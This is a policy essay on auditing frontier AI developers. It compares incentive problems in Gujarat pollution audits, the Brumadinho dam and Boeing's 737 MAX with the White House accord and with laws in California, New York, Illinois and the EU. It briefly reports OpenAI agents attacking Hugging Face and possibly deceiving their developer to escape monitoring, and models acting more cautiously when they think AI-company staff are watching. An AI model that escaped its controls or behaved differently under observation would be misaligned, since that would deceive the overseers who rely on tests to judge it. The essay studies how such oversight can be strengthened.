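The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new rules, because every plant under them got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would not work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win customers even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

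The evidence about individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Auditors working under those rules reported pollution 0.26 standard deviations higher once pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent surprise back-check at one of those plants. Extra income alone does not seem to have made auditors honest, since audit firms working under both sets of rules had that income and still filed lenient reports under the old rules.

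An AI developer that copied one of the four parts could therefore not count on getting the same result.

### The certified dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable for its owner, the mining company Vale.

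Engineers measure a dam's safety by dividing its strength by the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for conditions in which water can't drain out of the waste quickly enough. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, so the result should have stopped TÜV SÜD from signing off on the dam. In an email from May 2018, one of the engineers predicted that Vale would pressure the firm and ask whether it would sign even if the dam failed the test.

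Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale replaced consultants who would not certify the dam and gave the work to TÜV SÜD, which also sold Vale other services. In 2020 the prosecutors charged employees of both companies with homicide. Both companies have denied criminal wrongdoing.

As in Gujarat, the client chose the auditor, paid it and could replace it. TÜV SÜD's engineers already had the result they needed to refuse certification, so more access would not have helped. An honest calculation was especially valuable here because, according to an expert panel that later studied the collapse, the dam's instruments gave no clear warning before it failed.

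### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA cannot examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this for its 737 MAX, and the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to them by the time it approved the plane in 2017. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

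The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA engineers did not learn how powerful the software had become. MCAS contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots needed.

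The people doing the checking were under pressure in both cases, but at Boeing important information also failed to reach the regulator. Paying the Boeing employees from a central fund might have made them bolder, but it would not have given the new MCAS figure to an FAA engineer who didn't know to ask for it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers select for this work.

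Delegation is sometimes reasonable. Boeing's engineers knew its planes better than anyone at the FAA, and US airlines became extremely safe while the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. But the FAA still needed enough experts of its own to notice when a change required closer review.

### What could an AI auditor conclude?

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in what auditors can see, and so in what they can conclude.

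| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Abilities that only skilled testing reveals; gaps between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
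| 2: Moderate | Months; test logs, incident records, staff interviews and some access to the model's inner workings | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Years; any system, decision or employee, including internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
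| 4: Very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Larkfield reports that it tested all twelve safeguards but leaves out that four failed. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would probably miss this. A level 2 auditor could find the four failures in the test records. If Larkfield had forged those records, discovering the forgery would probably take a level 3 or 4 auditor.

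An auditor also has to measure things independently. One who copies figures from Larkfield's faulty dashboard repeats its errors.

Internal records can matter as much as tests of the model. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors who only used the model would not have found those concerns, but interviews with staff might have revealed them. METR's investigation of the attack, which involved six days at OpenAI, was shorter than a typical level 1 audit.

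The Gujarat results point to a weakness in levels 1 and 2, the only levels Brundage and colleagues consider feasible soon. At these levels the developer can still pay the auditor, and only level 3 requires the money to come from somewhere else. A level 2 auditor could therefore discover that Larkfield had cherry-picked its results and still have a financial reason to keep quiet.

Brundage and colleagues recognize this risk and want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits. They suggest the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or large customers, but they don't choose among these because there is so little evidence. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cause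 $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because a developer may not invite a nonprofit evaluator back after it publishes a harsh report. The plants in Gujarat, by contrast, could not turn away the auditors assigned to them.

### What happens after an outsider finds a problem?

An accurate audit is of little use if nobody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines whether AI companies publicly responded to outside findings. It covers 449 reports on advanced AI models, published by governments, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), there was no specific, proportionate company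 response on the public record.

A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly linked it to the finding. A company could easily fix a problem without meeting this definition. It might keep quiet about a repaired filter to avoid helping attackers, or retrain the model for several reasons without naming any of them. It might also have found the flaw before the outsiders did.

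If the documented responses were all genuine, companies acted on between 14% and 100% of the significant findings, so the 86% is the largest share they could have ignored. The public record does not narrow this range. But outsiders can't confirm a repair that a company doesn't disclose, so companies can't expect much credit for one.

Repeating the original tests on the companies' current models would provide better evidence. If an evaluator got past a filter in March and the same method still works in September, the company has not fixed the problem, regardless of what it has published. The researchers in Gujarat used a similar approach when they measured pollution after the audits had ended.

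The Belfer Center study found some policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding government action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those in industries such as food, drugs and transportation.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the controls work, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess those controls too. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

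The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves the choice of auditor largely open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

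| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | No rule; the developer hires the auditor |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No provision |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | No provision |
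| Standard for passing | Legal limits on pollutants | The same limits | The companies will develop standards together |
| Who receives the results | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer's board committee |
| Penalty for a bad result | A fine or closure | A fine or closure | None |

The accord's rules for hiring and checking auditors resemble those of the old Gujarat system, which produced the false reports. The accord also lacks the legal limits, reports to a regulator and penalties that even the old system had.

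Journalists and investors follow the companies that signed the accord more closely than they follow small textile plants, and a nonprofit auditor may care more about its mission than about keeping a client. But TÜV SÜD also had an international reputation to lose, so reputation is an unreliable safeguard. The accord's board committees could help, since directors can stop a release faster than most regulators can. Trump opposes new federal AI laws, so the alternative to the accord may have been no commitment to auditors at all.

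The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. It then has until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on board review is weaker, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same date.

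As of December 6, the deadline for hiring auditors was still more than three weeks away, and the companies had no deadline for a finished audit. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired that early could help write better standards, but would then be judging the company against the auditor's own advice.

The accord sets no qualifications for an auditor, so any of the four outside organizations that OpenAI has already invited to work inside the company could perhaps fill the role.

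### Who would check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and take away the accreditation of firms that did bad work. A government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts.

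METR, the AI lab Transluce and several other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard covers matters such as evaluators' access, independence and conflicts of interest. The accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These signatories know their own systems best, but they have an interest in standards they can easily pass.

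An oversight body could use back-checks on AI audits. Suppose Larkfield's auditor reports 50 test results and has softened five of them. If a second auditor repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, there is a 69% chance that they include at least one of the five. The second auditor would need the same version of the model and the same access, and Larkfield should not know in advance which tests will be repeated.

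Supervision alone does not guarantee good audits. The PCAOB already existed when most companies in Rice and Weber's sample reported that their faulty financial controls were effective. The FAA supervised Boeing's representatives and still did not learn how powerful MCAS had become. An oversight body would need enough skilled staff to redo some of the audit work, because reading finished reports would rarely reveal a softened result.

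### Are there enough auditors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand.

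If the field had 300 people and each of the accord's six signatories needed a team of 20, the audits would occupy 40% of the field. That may be possible, but it would leave few people to back-check the results or audit anyone else. Assigning auditors at random would also be hard if only one or two firms could do a particular job.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from several organizations, and that former employees of AI developers work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. They also warn that demanding more audits than the field can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners. The December 31 deadline carries that risk, which a company could reduce by hiring an auditor on time for a small, clearly described first audit and expanding the work later.

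### Can auditors protect secrets and stay independent?

An auditor with deep access could leak a company's trade secrets or let thieves steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Other industries handle similar risks by having outsiders work on the client's premises and making them liable for leaks. Software can also let an auditor run tests without seeing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

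Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to hide bad results. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that decisions about redactions will be "political and commercial".

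Some redactions are necessary, since nobody should publish instructions for getting past a weapons filter. A second outsider can read the full version and judge whether the redactions are fair. METR has done this for one of Anthropic's safety documents.

Chiodo says evaluators need access to people more than to documents, but that those who work inside a company may come to see the staff as friends and find it harder to criticize them. Edwards calls embedding evaluators this way "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Developers could limit this risk by replacing the evaluators regularly and having someone who has never worked at the company repeat part of their work.

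### When the model knows who is asking

Even an honest auditor with full access may get unrepresentative results. Researchers at Transluce reported in August that advanced models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behavior harder to notice.

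Chiodo wants auditors to sample the work a model does when it doesn't expect anyone to be watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors will probably need to sample ordinary sessions to see what a model does now and run deliberate tests to see what it might do in a rare situation. Neither method fully solves the problem, and Steinhardt says the field doesn't yet know how to.

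Other parts of an audit still work if the model behaves differently for auditors. An auditor can count how many sessions a monitor reads, time an emergency shutdown, or check whether a company recorded its pass marks before testing.

### False comfort

At Brumadinho, the mine's offices and canteen stood just below the certified dam, and many workers were there when it collapsed at lunchtime. A certificate can be dangerous if it leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Critics of AI audits fear something similar will happen if governments and customers treat a narrow check as proof that a model is safe.

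Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state in each report their level of assurance, what they did not examine and which changes would invalidate the result. A customer learns very little from "Larkfield passed an independent audit." A statement such as "In three weeks of standard tests, auditors found no sign that this version can carry out a new kind of cyberattack" is much harder to misread, and it stops applying when Larkfield changes the model.

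A clean report should be more reassuring when the auditor is skilled at finding faults and willing to report them. Suppose half of all developers have a serious fault, and an auditor finds such a fault 60% of the time. If the auditor reports 90% of the faults it finds, a clean report raises the chance that a developer is sound from 50% to 68%. If it reports only 20% of them, the chance rises to 53%. Before relying on a clean report, Larkfield's directors could ask how often the auditor has given a paying client a bad report, and whether those clients hired it again.

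## What can the law do about misleading safety reports?

A developer can report honestly, report misleadingly or say nothing. A legal duty to publish rules out saying nothing. A penalty for false statements discourages misleading reports, but only if someone is likely to find out. Duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a regulator's power to inspect all make detection more likely.

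California was the first US state to apply several of these tools to developers of the most capable AI models, through a law called SB 53 that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law reaches much of the industry, since 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based in California, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

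### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

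A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law sets no standard for how good the answer on each topic must be. For example, the developer has to describe how it "approaches" using third parties for outside testing, and "We decide case by case" might be enough.

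The maximum penalty for a false or misleading statement is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause names only large ones.

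California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law. California's emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

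The remaining category, deceiving the developer to get around monitoring, excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and the developer is the first to judge whether to report. A law that also covered near misses, such as any escape from a test environment, would leave developers less room to interpret it in their own favor.

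SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any director accused in them.

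These protections make honesty less risky for an engineer who would otherwise sign a false report, but they have gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and the list of protected disclosures doesn't include telling a journalist. An engineer on a product team might not count as a safety employee, though California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation.

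SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's systems or repeat its tests.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's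 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amended act still improves on California's in two ways. According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. For example, the office could require developers to publish what they learned after an incident.

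Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

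These rules would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. Nobody repeats the auditor's work. The audits also check whether companies met "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it, so a company with low standards could pass easily. The audit does usefully cover the section of the act that forbids misleading statements. An auditor who takes this seriously would compare the company's public statements with its internal records.

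The European Union relies less on self-report. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers one way to comply, though Meta refused to sign it. Developers that sign agree to send the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They also agree to let independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

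The European Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a request, and the word "incomplete" covers selective statements.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
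| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | In the AI law | None in the AI law | In the AI law | Under a general EU directive |
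| Government power to test models | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's for a single violation.

### Enforcement so far

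In early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules were in force, and no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known. SB 53 came closest to a test in February, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the complaint's caption did not cite SB 53.

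The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios then reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

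The FTC can subpoena internal emails and test records, which gives it some of the investigative power that SB 53 lacks. But it doesn't enforce any duty to publish a safety report, and it usually responds to a first deceptive statement by ordering the company to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. A cautious company might therefore say less wherever no other law requires it to speak.

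### A precise promise or a vague one

SB 53 makes a developer's published framework binding, which gives it a reason to promise little. Suppose Larkfield has to describe its monitor. It could write, "We will not release a model unless staff act within an hour on 80 of 100 planted harmful sessions," or just, "We will use monitoring appropriate to the risk."

Larkfield thinks there is a 30% chance that the monitor will miss its target at the next release. Keeping the precise promise would then mean a two-week delay costing $70 million. If Larkfield broke the promise and released the model on time, it would have a 25% chance of being exposed, which would bring a $1 million fine and $40 million in lost business. Breaking the promise would therefore cost about $10 million on average (25% of $41 million), far less than the delay, so a cynical Larkfield would break it. Before the test, the precise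 promise therefore has an expected cost of about $3 million (30% of $10 million), while the vague one costs almost nothing.

A larger fine makes the promise more believable but less attractive to make. If the fine were $300 million, breaking the promise would cost $85 million on average, so Larkfield would accept the delay instead. But the expected cost of making the promise would rise to $21 million (30% of $70 million). The vague promise would still cost almost nothing, because it is hard to prove that monitoring wasn't "appropriate".

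Larkfield could also make the precise promise and weaken it later. SB 53 lets it lower the mark from 80 to 60 if it publishes the change and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that under the law companies basically have to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". That makes a precise promise less risky for a company, and readers can at least see when it has been weakened. But the company has 30 days to publish the change, so it might release the model before readers learn of the lower mark.

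The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion to judge that the model couldn't work alone for long periods and so didn't need the extra safeguards. It called its framework ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". If the framework had named a test and a score, outsiders would have had much less to argue about.

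Vague wording weakens the other legal tools too. An engineer can't easily show that her employer broke a promise to do what is "appropriate", so it is harder for her to claim protection for reporting a violation. An auditor in Illinois would have nothing definite to check. New York's new office could try to penalize vagueness itself by requiring each framework to name its tests, pass marks and deadlines. But officials would have to update such rules often, and a badly chosen test could push every developer to prepare for the same wrong thing.

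### When a fine discourages confession

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation even if it reports the breach itself. Suppose Larkfield discovers such a breach and thinks outsiders have a 20% chance of finding it. Reporting the breach could bring a $1 million fine, while keeping quiet carries an expected fine of $200,000. If Larkfield also tells the public that it complied, it commits a second violation and the expected fine rises to $400,000, still less than the $1 million it risks by reporting.

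Admitting a breach would be cheaper than hiding it only if the fine for an admitted breach were less than a fifth of the total for a hidden one. California may not need a new law for this. SB 53 ties penalties to the severity of the violation, so the attorney general could announce that he will seek little or no penalty for an accidental breach that a company reports promptly and fixes. The FAA's leniency towards pilots who report their own mistakes is a precedent, and an AI rule would need limits like the FAA's so that companies couldn't escape penalties for carelessness just by filing a report.

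Confidentiality also makes it easier for developers to admit incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the emergency office will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. But this means the public can't compare a developer's reports to the state with its public statements. The state could make that comparison if it had enough skilled staff, and a developer that expected it to would have less reason to give the state and the public different accounts.

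### Trust but verify, or permission first?

Companies can update voluntary pledges quickly as the technology changes, and a pledge can cover matters on which legislators disagree. But companies can also drop their pledges quickly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development. The White House accord has the same weakness.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so it rewards them for being safe rather than looking safe, and no official has to decide in advance which tests matter. It works poorly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If Larkfield is worth $20 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million, but Larkfield can expect to pay only $20 million because it can't pay more than it is worth. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they give companies a reason not to write down what they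 know.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends California's approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad methods, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Because companies have most of the expertise, the report favors letting them design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

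This is a good argument for starting with disclosure. But SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because the state receives reports without any power of its own to test them, and legislators dropped a plan to require outside audits from 2030. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need stronger ways to evaluate models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Carnegie also discloses that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at California's emergency office, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Readers should know about these moves, though they don't make the argument wrong.

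Licensing would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, so the regulator could refuse a vague safety case without proving that anyone lied. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

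Licensing could make overstatement worse if the regulator relied on the developer's own results, because an honest bad result would then block a company's release as well as embarrass it. Supervisors had approved the German banks' risk models, and the estimates were still too low. A licensing agency would need its own testers, or testers whom the developer can't choose, and very few people are qualified to do the work.
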